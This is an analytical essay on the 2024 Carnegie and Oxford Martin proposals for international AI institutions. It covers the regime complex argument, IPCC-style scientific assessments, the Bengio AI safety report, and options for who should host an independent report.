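# The 2024 Carnegie and Oxford proposals for international scientific assessment of AI and for global AI institutions

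## The search for an international body on AI, 2023 to May 2024

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington, published two papers on how countries might govern artificial intelligence (AI) together. In the first, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expected overlapping institutions to develop around AI, with no world agency in charge of the rest. In the second, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (August 2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues made a narrower proposal for two separate international reports on the science of AI, one produced by the UN with governments and the other written by independent scientists. Carnegie prepared the second paper with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the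 University of Oxford.

When the two papers appeared, the debate over international oversight of AI was about a year old. Supporters had been looking for existing bodies to copy, first the agency that inspects nuclear facilities and then the panel that reports on climate science. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was already preparing an international report on AI safety commissioned by the British government. The UN has since appointed its own scientific panel on AI.

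### From inspectors to report writers

The nuclear model came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 22 May 2023 three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, posted *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short essay on future systems far more capable than human-level AI. They thought it conceivable that AI would outdo experts in most fields within ten years. They wrote that projects to build superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its AI counterpart would have authority over any project above a set threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed its models. The founders hoped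 that tracking computing power and energy use would make the scheme workable. Companies could adopt parts of it voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then write it into their own rules. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The founders judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies, so the scheme would not have covered OpenAI's own products at the time.

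António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea within weeks. At a press conference on 12 June, he said he would be favourable to an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He also said that only member states could create it, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported. A Secretary-General can set up a group of advisers without them, and at the same press conference Guterres promised one, which became the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the UN advisory body). It began work on 26 October 2023 for a twelve-month term, with 39 members from 33 countries whom the UN had selected from over 2,000 nominations.

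A day later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a panel with much less power than an inspectorate. It would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which sums up climate science for governments. Experts from around the world would regularly evaluate what AI could do, what risks it posed and when it might reach particular milestones. The panel would have no regulatory power and would leave subjects other than safety and security to other forums. Mustafa Suleyman then ran the AI company Inflection, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was Carnegie's president from 2021 to 2026. Their co-authors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

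The proposed panel would have gone further than the IPCC by helping to produce measures of AI progress where no agreed ones existed. It would also have protected companies' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. That is a sensible way to get access, though two of the seven authors ran companies whose systems the panel would have assessed. The authors listed stable funding, broad international support and protection from politicisation as matters for further discussion, which left most of the difficulties of founding such a body unresolved.

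Governments again settled for something smaller. The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, the European Union and 29 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to support a single report on the state of the science, but they did not create a new organisation.

The UN AI Advisory Body published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 21 December 2023. Its members had reviewed eleven existing organisations, including the IAEA and the IPCC, and decided that an exact copy of any of them would not suit AI. They listed seven functions that international governance should perform and ranked them by "institutional hardness", from horizon scanning and building scientific consensus at the soft end to compliance with norms at the hard end. For the scientific function, they wanted an independent, expert-led process similar to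 the IPCC, with reports perhaps every six months and arrangements for access to information held inside companies. They did not rule out binding global rules with enforcement.

Klein and Patrick took this document as a sign that the search for one agency had faded, because the members presumed there would be several institutions. The text is a little less definite. One passage refers to "an institution or a network of institutions" under the UN, and the headline of the UN's press release (2023) mentions tasks for "a potential institution on AI governance". Elsewhere, though, the members describe new and existing bodies as nodes in a network, which is much closer to Klein and Patrick's reading than to OpenAI's inspectorate.

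### How scientific assessments work

By the end of 2023, nearly everyone named the IPCC as the model for an international body on AI. The UK government later cited it as an inspiration too, when it announced the principles for the Bengio report. The IPCC's admirers in AI policy were mostly drawn to the way it brings experts together. Its most distinctive feature is that governments approve its summaries, but neither the principles of Suleyman and colleagues nor the British rules include this step.

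A scientific assessment is a report in which experts sum up existing research for governments, without doing new research. It is mainly used to give countries that disagree about what to do a common account of the facts. The experts estimate how likely or how severe a harm is, and leave the choice of response to politicians. Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but concede that it does not guarantee cooperation. They describe three UN-linked bodies that produce this understanding and differ mainly in how much say governments have over the text of the assessments.

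The IPCC is a panel of 195 member countries. According to its website, the panel decides by consensus on its budget and on the scope and outline of each report. The scientists who write the report assess published literature and do no original research for it. They use defined terms to show how certain they are of each finding, a practice described in the IPCC's fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* (2024).

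IPCC reports are drafted in several rounds. Outside experts review a first draft. Experts and governments then review a second draft, along with an early version of the short summary for policymakers, and governments send written comments on the final draft of that summary (IPCC fact sheet on its review process, 2024). Finally, government delegates meet in plenary and go through the summary line by line until they agree on it, with the scientists in the room to make sure that every change remains consistent with the underlying report. Governments "accept" the full report as a comprehensive and balanced account without debating its sentences. After that, authors may change it only to correct minor errors or to keep it consistent with the summary (IPCC fact sheet, *How does the IPCC approve reports?*, 2024).

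A government cannot easily disown a text it has agreed to word by word. De Pryck and Hulme (2022) write in *Governmental Approval* that approval makes member states active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of its content. But the process is slow and may make the assessment less candid. A full cycle takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues, who also mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

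The need for consensus can also halt a body's work altogether. In October 2026, at a meeting in Ethiopia, the climate panel's member countries failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when to publish their next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Varadhan (2026) wrote in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* that the impasse had by then lasted nearly three years. In early December the panel settled its budget dispute but not the one over the reports, according to AFP's *Climate panel settles budget row but report deadlock persists* (2026).

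The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has a similar but more flexible structure. Governments help to set the objectives, scope and outline of each assessment, then approve its summary, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. IPBES forms working groups as needed and dissolves them afterwards, while the IPCC keeps fixed ones. Its authors may use indigenous and local knowledge, government reports and other material that has not been peer reviewed, if they judge it relevant and credible. Pouget and colleagues think this flexibility made IPBES somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy, and they cite a 2019 review which found that it needed to do more to engage important stakeholders and feed into policy.

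Governments have the least control over UNSCEAR, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. The UN General Assembly appoints its scientists, who come from 31 countries. Governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but they do not approve the final reports. The committee reports directly to the General Assembly, which then passes resolutions acknowledging its work, and these give the work political standing. The arrangement works partly because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology, the two topics its member states would be most likely to quarrel over.

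### How the Bengio report was made

The Bletchley summit closed with a UK government statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which set out the basic terms for the report. The UK would commission Bengio as chair and provide the secretariat. The report would cover only the most capable AI models, summarise existing research and make no recommendations on policy or regulation. The countries at the summit would have representatives on an Expert Advisory Panel.

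The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published on 1 February 2024, set out the rules of procedure, which gave those representatives only an advisory role. Bengio, as chair, had the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, down to the wording. The panel was to meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat were to seek consensus among its members, but he decided where they could not reach it. A panel member who still objected to the near-final version could do no more than have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

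One nominee, the Irish member, recorded a dissent. Pouget and colleagues quote the member's concern that the tone of the interim edition was "excessively negative". The British rules put the dissent in a note at the back and left the text unchanged, whereas under IPCC rules a country with that complaint could have held up the summary until the wording changed.

The interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio 2024) came out in May 2024, in the week before a second summit, held in Seoul. It took about six months and drew on some 75 experts, including panel nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Among the nominees were officials from the US Department of Commerce and the Turkish industry ministry, professors from São Paulo and Madras, and a scientist from Sony. A separate group of 16 wrote the report, with Daniel Privitera of the KIRA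 Center as lead writer and support from a larger group of senior advisers. One of the writers, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, later co-wrote the August Carnegie paper with 23 others, so that paper's judgements on the Bengio report do not come entirely from outsiders.

The British government was closely involved throughout. Its AI Safety Institute, which tests and studies advanced AI, housed the secretariat, which advised Bengio on the choice of writers and coordinated edits after the panel's comments. The Crown owned the copyright. Pouget and colleagues object that the UK set the procedures unilaterally and that most of the few dozen countries involved were rich. There is less to complain about in the handling of the text itself. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the government had agreed to complete independence for the scientists, and the rules gave him the final say as chair. This would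 not have reassured a reader who distrusted the UK or Bengio, because no other government had a vote.

On sources the writers were freer than the IPCC, which relies on peer-reviewed literature. Much research on advanced AI appears without peer review because the field moves too fast to wait for it, so the writers admitted unreviewed work if it was of "high quality". They gave six criteria. A source should

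- make an original contribution
- engage with the existing literature and interpret it accurately
- discuss possible objections in good faith
- describe its methods and defend the choice of them
- state the limitations of those methods
- have been influential among scientists.

The last criterion is hard for a paper a few weeks old to meet. The writers did not say how they weighed the criteria against one another. Classified material, companies' unpublished data and submissions from the public were ineligible.

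Bengio and the writers limited the scope, partly for lack of time. They covered general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and concentrated on those at least as capable as the leading models of early 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. They left out autonomous weapons and narrow systems built for one task, such as screening job applicants, and mentioned the benefits of AI only in passing. They sorted the risks into three groups: malicious use, such as scams and cyberattacks; malfunctions, from biased decisions to loss of human control; and wider effects on society, such as job losses and the concentration of the market in a few firms.

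Where experts disagreed, the writers said so. They reported, for instance, that some experts thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. Governments negotiating the text line by line would have struggled to agree on that sentence, or would have spent days on it, but it also gives a minister little to act on.

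Bengio, too, described the project on his website as "inspired by" the IPCC. Its procedure was closer to that of UNSCEAR, where governments comment and scientists decide, but here one scientist made the decision and the project had no backing from the General Assembly. It also lacked UNSCEAR's permanence. The British rules provided for two editions of a single report, the second due at the end of 2024, and for the secretariat to "explore options" for continuing after that.

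## March 2024: the case for many institutions instead of one

A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions on one subject, none of which has authority over the others. Klein and Patrick used climate change as their example. Governments negotiate under a UN framework convention, and a separate treaty, the Montreal Protocol, protects the ozone layer. The IPCC reports on the science, the Green Climate Fund provides money, and the World Bank runs its own climate initiatives. The G20 group of large economies, a coalition of cities and an alliance of financial firms also address the subject. Klein and Patrick expected a regime complex to develop for AI too. They treated cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

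In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) had already described the existing arrangements for AI as a regime complex and called them "strongly decentralized". Klein and Patrick added a close look at the bodies that others wanted to copy, and at how rivalry between states would limit them.

### Three reasons and two costs

Klein and Patrick gave three reasons why a regime complex suits AI. First, governments have to do several different jobs at once, such as learning what the technology can do, widening access to it and restraining its military use, and separate institutions can divide the work. Second, each institution can have members suited to its subject. The UN can handle subjects that need every country, small groups of like-minded states can handle more divisive ones, and companies can have formal seats where their cooperation is essential.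 Third, a regime complex can make progress without treaties. Klein and Patrick thought treaties would be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term, so governments would have to start with declarations and voluntary codes, which they could revise as the technology changed.

The arrangement has two main drawbacks. With nobody in charge, institutions duplicate some work and leave gaps elsewhere, and governments are harder to hold to account. Governments can also go "forum shopping", in which a country that dislikes one body turns to another or founds a rival. Klein and Patrick wanted countries to limit the incoherence by negotiating shared principles early, and to limit the rivalry by keeping competitors in the same forums where possible. They thought the UK had been prudent to invite China to Bletchley.

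Their own evidence suggests that shared principles are a weak remedy. They observed that the G7 group of rich democracies, UNESCO and China's foreign ministry already described good AI with the same adjectives, such as "ethical" and "trustworthy", while national rules were diverging. For example, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) noted in *Global AI governance* that every G20 member supports fairness in AI, yet the EU restricts facial recognition in the name of fairness while China permits systems that recognise a person's ethnicity.

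Klein and Patrick divided AI governance into four functions: scientific understanding, standards, sharing the benefits, and collective security. For each function, they assessed how well the existing bodies most often proposed as models fitted.

### Scientific understanding

The paper used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as its model for the scientific assessment of AI. It favored the IPCC's neutrality on policy, which would make a similar panel on AI easier to accept for governments that regulate the technology in different ways. It also favored the IPCC's special reports on single topics, and suggested one on the extent of existential risk from AI. But a report on AI written at the IPCC's pace would be out of date by the time it appeared.

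They suggested several ways to speed up the work. Governments could split it among separate panels, as they do for the ozone layer. The new body could also watch for emerging dangers and warn governments in real time, as the Financial Stability Board does for the global financial system. To cover the time between reports, it could run a clearinghouse, a register of current civilian research and recent breakthroughs, like the one countries already use to share information on genetically modified organisms.

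The role of companies was harder to settle. A panel on AI would depend on them for access to the newest models, and Klein and Patrick thought industry might need heavy representation among those writing the panel's reports. But the reports would inform decisions on how to regulate those same companies, so governments might want to keep final control. Klein and Patrick presented these as alternatives but did not choose between them. Their clearinghouse would face the same difficulty, since companies make most of the breakthroughs it would register.

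### Standards

People who want a world agency for AI standards usually cite two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization. Both write technical rules and audit how governments apply them. The maritime agency has no enforcement powers, but ICAO's members are expected to close their airspace to an airline that breaks its rules.

Klein and Patrick thought AI was more like electricity than like aviation or shipping, which are single industries. They argued that one agency could not write good rules for every use of AI, and preferred to teach existing agencies about AI and let each handle its own field, with the World Health Organization covering medicine and ICAO covering aircraft. They also objected that governments run the aviation and shipping agencies, while companies dominate AI. Another obstacle was that both agencies rest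 on treaties that nearly every country has joined, which the rivalry between the West and China makes hard to repeat.

As an alternative, Klein and Patrick suggested a club of countries modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. The task force writes standards, checks countries' laws against them and names the countries that fall short. The arrangement is informal, but banks tend to reduce their business with blacklisted countries, and the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have since accepted its standards. A similar body could rate countries on their AI rules. The G7 could begin by checking who was following its voluntary 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Klein and Patrick warned that Russia, China and their partners might form rival clubs, and that poorer countries might resent another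 set of standards written by rich ones.

The incentives are also a problem. Banks avoid blacklisted countries because doing business there is risky, but an AI company might move to a country because its rules are lax. Klein and Patrick hoped common standards would prevent such moves.

The G7 followed up on its code through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which opened in February 2025, companies describe their own practices. The first round produced 25 reports. A simpler version followed in May 2026, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). They include OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Participation is voluntary, and the scheme has no equivalent of the task force's blacklist. The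 OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has gone further, at least formally, by opening the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Klein and Patrick had seen the draft as a chance for Western countries to present a united front, if they could agree on whether it covered private companies. The negotiators let each country choose how to cover companies. Norway applies the treaty's principles to them directly, the EU relies on its own AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

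The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, the UK and Japan (Council of Europe, 2026). It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, its entry in the Dutch government's treaty database showed one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state.

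### Sharing the benefits

One of two very different models proposed for spreading access to AI came from global health. Gavi, a vaccine alliance, negotiates lower prices with manufacturers or shares the cost with governments, and the Global Fund pays for countries' own plans to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. A similar fund for AI would let each government decide whether it most needed computing power, data or trained staff.

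The other was the nuclear bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, as long as they accept safeguards against diverting it to weapons. In an AI version, a country would receive models, computing power or money in return for meeting safety standards and avoiding certain uses.

Klein and Patrick expected a compromise. Donors would want safeguards, because AI can be destabilising in ways that a vaccine cannot, but they would not get nuclear-style ones. The nuclear bargain worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear material, which left other countries with no alternative supplier. A country that disliked Western terms for AI could turn to China, which sets fewer political conditions on its aid.

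Neither model deals with data. Companies in rich countries need data from poorer countries to make their AI models work better there, and Klein and Patrick asked how the poorer countries should be paid for it. They suggested looking at the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement that gives countries a share of the profits from their genetic resources. They admitted there is less agreement on whether a state owns data the way it owns genetic resources.

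Money has been slow to arrive. In a 2025 report, Guterres described a Global Fund for AI with an initial target of one to three billion dollars, mostly from voluntary contributions, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. UN Geneva (2026) reported that he was still asking for three billion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By then, member states had formed a network to help developing countries build AI skills and capacity, according to the South Asian Herald (2026). In July 2026, China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, as Mills (2026) reported in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. It looks much like the rival coalition that Klein and Patrick had worried about.

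### Security and the atomic energy comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency was the favourite model for controlling dangerous AI, and Klein and Patrick understood its appeal. It has 178 members, and it both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy. They judged its overall record impressive despite its failure in North Korea. Like nuclear technology, AI has civilian and military uses, and nearly universal membership would give an AI agency legitimacy.

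The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because AI would be harder to inspect. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which is hard to obtain, and a programme so large that even a government struggles to hide it. AI is a broad family of technologies, and all but the most advanced chips spread easily. Private companies also do most of the development and have little to gain from slowing down, so any treaty would have to specify legal duties for companies as well as states.

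The politics of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a concrete threat, and the knowledge that each side could destroy the other eventually pushed Washington and Moscow towards restraint. Klein and Patrick called the existential risk from AI theoretical "for now", and saw the United States and China racing each other with no comparable reason to stop. Roberts and colleagues noted that the nuclear agency, founded in 1957, gained real powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and that a consensus on the danger helped it. They also thought that technology companies, with so much money at stake, would be more likely to capture an AI agency than the nuclear industry was to capture the nuclear one.

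Part of this case does not apply to the agency that OpenAI's founders had proposed. Their threshold would have limited it to the most powerful projects, which need advanced chips that inspectors could have counted. Klein and Patrick left those chips out of their argument that AI spreads easily, and by their own figures, five economies design and produce over 90 percent of specialised chips. The lack of a shared interest in restraint is a more serious objection, because it applies to a narrow agency as much as to a broad one.

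Export controls would use the same bottleneck. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group follow common guidelines on what they sell and to whom, and a similar group could restrict sales of advanced chips. Western governments would then be trying to deprive China of technology while asking it to behave responsibly. Models and algorithms are also much harder to stop at a border than hardware.

Klein and Patrick had more hope for informal steps. Countries could share information on the AI systems their armed forces deploy, much as Cold War rivals set up a hotline and told each other about their forces. Klein and Patrick also thought a system for crisis warning and response might be feasible fairly soon. For remote but catastrophic risks, they pointed to asteroid tracking, in which countries share observations and rehearse their responses, though AI systems, unlike asteroids, have owners with trade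 secrets.

Little has come of the security function so far. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) called cooperation between the United States and China "tentative and narrow" and said its most concrete work was on preventing accidental conflict from autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Guterres asked the General Assembly to work towards a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight. President Trump told the same meeting that the United States would not join any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

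### Prediction or recommendation?

Klein and Patrick had forecast roughly this order of progress. They expected a scientific body to come first, because the task was more technical than political. Standards would take longer, and Western countries might adopt stricter ones than the UN could. Sharing the benefits would be contentious, though competition between the West and China would give poorer countries some bargaining power. Broad agreement on security would be hardest. The scientific part of the forecast has come true. A UN panel presented a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

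It is less clear whether they were also recommending a regime complex. They opened and closed by saying what the world "will likely see", and called it "something less elegant" than a single institution. In between, they described the approach as "well-suited to AI" and listed what it should achieve. Patrick had already shown sympathy for this kind of approach in 2014, when he made a case for "good enough" global governance in *Foreign Affairs*. They seem to have predicted a regime complex and advised governments to make the best of it.

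The prediction that many institutions would govern AI was fairly safe, because there will always be some fragmentation without a world government, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) pointed out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*. The recommendation to govern AI this way needs more support. Two of the three reasons for it, the choice of members and progress without treaties, are mostly about what governments will accept. They do not show that a single agency would govern AI worse if governments agreed to one.

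### Would one institution work better?

Cihon and colleagues had tried to answer that question using the history of other international bodies. A central institution can settle conflicts that separate ones leave unresolved. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons because they spare the ozone layer, although they are potent greenhouse gases. No environmental body had the authority to resolve the contradiction, and it lasted for decades. A single institution is also cheaper to take part in, since small states and civil society groups cannot send experts to every meeting. Klein and Patrick did not list this drawback of having many institutions, even though they wanted poorer countries to have more influence.

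Central institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. They can also be brittle, because one failure affects every issue they handle, and they often have to weaken their rules to attract more members. Forum shopping can help or hurt. Developed countries moved intellectual property to the World Trade Organization over the protests of developing countries, but campaigners won a ban on landmines by leaving a forum that had stalled.

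Cihon and colleagues concluded that whether to centralise depends on the design of the central body, and that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They advised monitoring whether existing institutions avoid contradicting each other, coordinate and fill gaps, and centralising further if they don't. Klein and Patrick proposed no comparable test, so it is unclear what would have changed their minds.

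Kerry and colleagues went further in defending fragmentation. They saw duplication as a benefit because governments can try several approaches at once, and some will succeed where others fail. They pointed to the internet, which has no central governing body. The argument is persuasive for technical standards, where a failed attempt does little harm, but less so for preventing a catastrophe, which a single gap may allow. They accepted that no broad agreement on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree.

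Roberts and colleagues argued that the regime complex already existed but was weak. Fewer than a quarter of the 193 countries that adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 had worked with UNESCO to put the proposed tools into practice. Roberts and colleagues wanted governments to coordinate and strengthen existing bodies before creating new ones, because each new body risks diluting authority further. They drew on climate policy, where governments turned to a more decentralised approach after the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed.

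The two papers differed most over scientific assessment. Roberts and colleagues wanted an expert body to give the other institutions common goals. They preferred the UN for this role but doubted that it could provide such a body. The IPCC had built on decades of cooperation among climate scientists, and AI had no equivalent. They proposed the OECD as a stopgap, preferably with a mandate from the G20 so that non-member countries would take its work seriously. Klein and Patrick thought that no existing institution could do the job, and expected a new one to develop from the Bengio report.

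## August 2024: the proposal for two separate scientific reports

Five months after Klein and Patrick's paper appeared, Pouget and colleagues advised governments to support two scientific reports on AI, because they thought no single report could be scientifically independent and also win the support of governments worldwide. A decision was due because the British mandate for the Bengio report was about to run out and UN members were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy whose drafts included a scientific panel on AI. Diplomats were discussing these plans privately, but there was little public debate about how they would fit together.

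The paper came out of a July 2024 workshop for experts on AI and international relations, which Carnegie and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held under the Chatham House rule. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers cannot tell how much support each idea had. The paper has 24 authors and includes a note that they do not necessarily agree with every point. Most worked at think tanks and universities, and one worked at the non-profit research lab of the AI company Cohere. One of the 24, Matthijs Maas, had co-written the 2020 paper on whether to centralise AI governance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists two of the 24 among its writers: Scott Singer of Carnegie and Kwan Yee Ng, who had also worked on the interim edition.

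### Four criticisms of the interim edition

Pouget and colleagues thought the interim edition was the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. They also made four criticisms, but regarded the faults as inevitable compromises in such a new and urgent project.

They found the scope too narrow because it covered only general-purpose AI and left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which were already having large effects on society.

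The report also concentrated on risks, although many countries and companies cared at least as much about the benefits. Pouget and colleagues cited the Irish dissent on this point, but its full text, which Bengio printed at the back of the interim edition, supports them only in part. The Irish member, Ciarán Seoighe, feared that the report would influence policymakers less if its language made the future look bleak whatever they did, but he did not ask for more on the benefits. His second note is closer to the complaint about scope. In it he asked for more on the effects of generative AI on education and democracy, and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission.

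Their third criticism was of the UK's control over the rules and the small number of countries involved.

Finally, they objected that the writers had relied only on published sources. In a note at the end of the interim edition, Bengio had already invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition, and explained that he had kept company representatives out of the interim one to avoid conflicts of interest. By 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were all reviewing drafts, though a company can do this without disclosing any unpublished data.

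### Why one report could not do everything

Ideally, Pouget and colleagues wanted a rigorous report at least once a year on every important aspect of AI, with current data and contributions from around the world. Governments would accept and use its findings, but its writers would not recommend policies. These aims conflict, and Pouget and colleagues doubted that any single organisation could achieve them all in one process.

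Breadth conflicts with speed and focus. A report on the dangers of the most advanced systems would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the economic benefits of AI, including many low-income countries as well as China and France, which want to develop their own AI industries. A broad report would take longer and give governments more to argue about, and the UK and the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk. The Bengio series has moved in both directions. In 2024 Bengio wanted the next edition to include more on the environment and on unequal access to AI. The 2026 edition then dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

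Speed also conflicts with the usual standards of scientific evidence, because a report that waited for peer review would miss the latest work. The interim edition cited the developers' own reports on GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 to describe the newest models. It marked sources from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers could at least see where the evidence came from.

Companies hold most of the current data, which makes it hard for a report to be both up to date and independent. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay published on the OECD's AI website in autumn 2024, endorsed the two-report plan. According to the essay, industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and academia produced 15. It also reports that by 2022, more than 70 percent of new AI PhDs were going into industry and fewer than 20 percent were staying in academia, down from 42 percent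 in 2011. A report that excluded everyone with company ties would lose much of the available expertise.

The most difficult conflict is between scientific independence and political acceptance. The IPCC gains acceptance by letting governments approve its summaries, but this makes its work somewhat slower and less candid. Pouget and colleagues thought political interests were most likely to weaken a text where the evidence is uncertain, such as in estimates of how likely a future scenario is.

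Intergovernmental bodies also take a long time to set up. Scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss the warming climate. The IPCC followed in 1988 and published its first report two years later. When the OECD essay appeared, some people in the AI industry were predicting human-level AI within three years.

Two reports would resolve only some of these conflicts. One can be broad and the other narrow, and governments can have a large role in just one of them. But the independent scientists writing the fast report on advanced AI would still have to use evidence that hasn't been peer reviewed, and they would still need data from the companies they are assessing.

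### A report with governments and a report by scientists

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to use its main advantage, its ability to bring governments together. Scientists and officials would write the UN report jointly, much as they do at the IPCC, over a cycle of several years. It would cover AI's benefits as well as a wide range of risks. Governments would negotiate the exact scope, preferably choosing subjects that need international coordination and that no other body covers. Separate working groups could keep the report useful to countries at different stages of AI development. Pouget and colleagues also valued the negotiations themselves, because participants work in other international forums and on domestic policy.

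*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* acknowledged that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, because similar bodies have since failed to gain the same influence and the IPCC itself has become more politicised. It saw the biodiversity platform, IPBES, as another possible model, but was less favourable to the radiation committee, UNSCEAR, because governments have such a small role in it. A UN report written by scientists alone might pay too little attention to AI risks and still lack political support, which is the main reason for going through the UN.

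*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, repeats the proposal's advice to cover benefits and involve policymakers. The UN chose an annual report, against the proposal's advice on timing, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025).

The independent report would continue the work of the Bengio report. It would appear at least once a year, cover only the risks of advanced AI, and summarise existing research. An international group of independent academics would have editorial control, which the British rules had given to the chair. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would not negotiate the answers. The scientists would therefore be freer to publish forecasts and scenarios, which governments could easily politicise. Bengio and colleagues have since used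 both more, with help from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

Pouget and colleagues also wanted the independent report to involve more countries, draw on more kinds of data, and have a permanent host with long-term funding. They suggested the British arrangement might have to continue until a new host was ready.

### Choosing a host

The host would take over the British government's role as secretariat. Pouget and colleagues judged the candidates on four criteria:

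- competence, meaning money, connections, expertise and experience
- independence, or the ability to learn from governments and companies without falling under the control of any of them
- robustness, or the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes among members or funders
- global inclusiveness, with participation at the very least from the countries most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI.

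They rated three candidates.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network of AI safety institutes was the natural successor, since the British institute already housed the secretariat. Ten countries and the EU had committed to setting up institutes and planned to link them. The British and American institutes had recruited good technical staff and had close connections to AI companies, but others were new and varied widely in resources, so the network's competence was uncertain. Governments had created the institutes to oversee companies independently, but they also funded the institutes and could influence them. The network rated well for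 robustness because it was small and technical and its members were on good terms. Its small size also made it rate badly for inclusiveness. It had fewer countries than had supported the Bengio report at Bletchley, most of them rich, and it was unclear whether China would form an institute or be welcome in the network.

The OECD was "arguably a more reliable choice" than the network. It had long produced regular expert reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and had already worked on AI principles and on the reporting scheme for the G7's Hiroshima code. But it normally needs consensus among its 38 member governments, which limits its independence, and its members had begun to disagree about advanced AI. The OECD had absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, a wider group then chaired by India, but neither body included China. Its attempts to bring in other countries had not always worked, for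 example in the negotiations over a global tax treaty.

The International Science Council is a non-governmental organisation that brings together scientific bodies from around the world, including the US National Academies, so it was rated strongly for independence and inclusiveness. Its weakness was funding. It often raises money for one project at a time, so a yearly report would depend on donors, and a dispute among them could put the work at risk. It had also only recently expanded its work on AI, and companies might take it less seriously than they would a government body.

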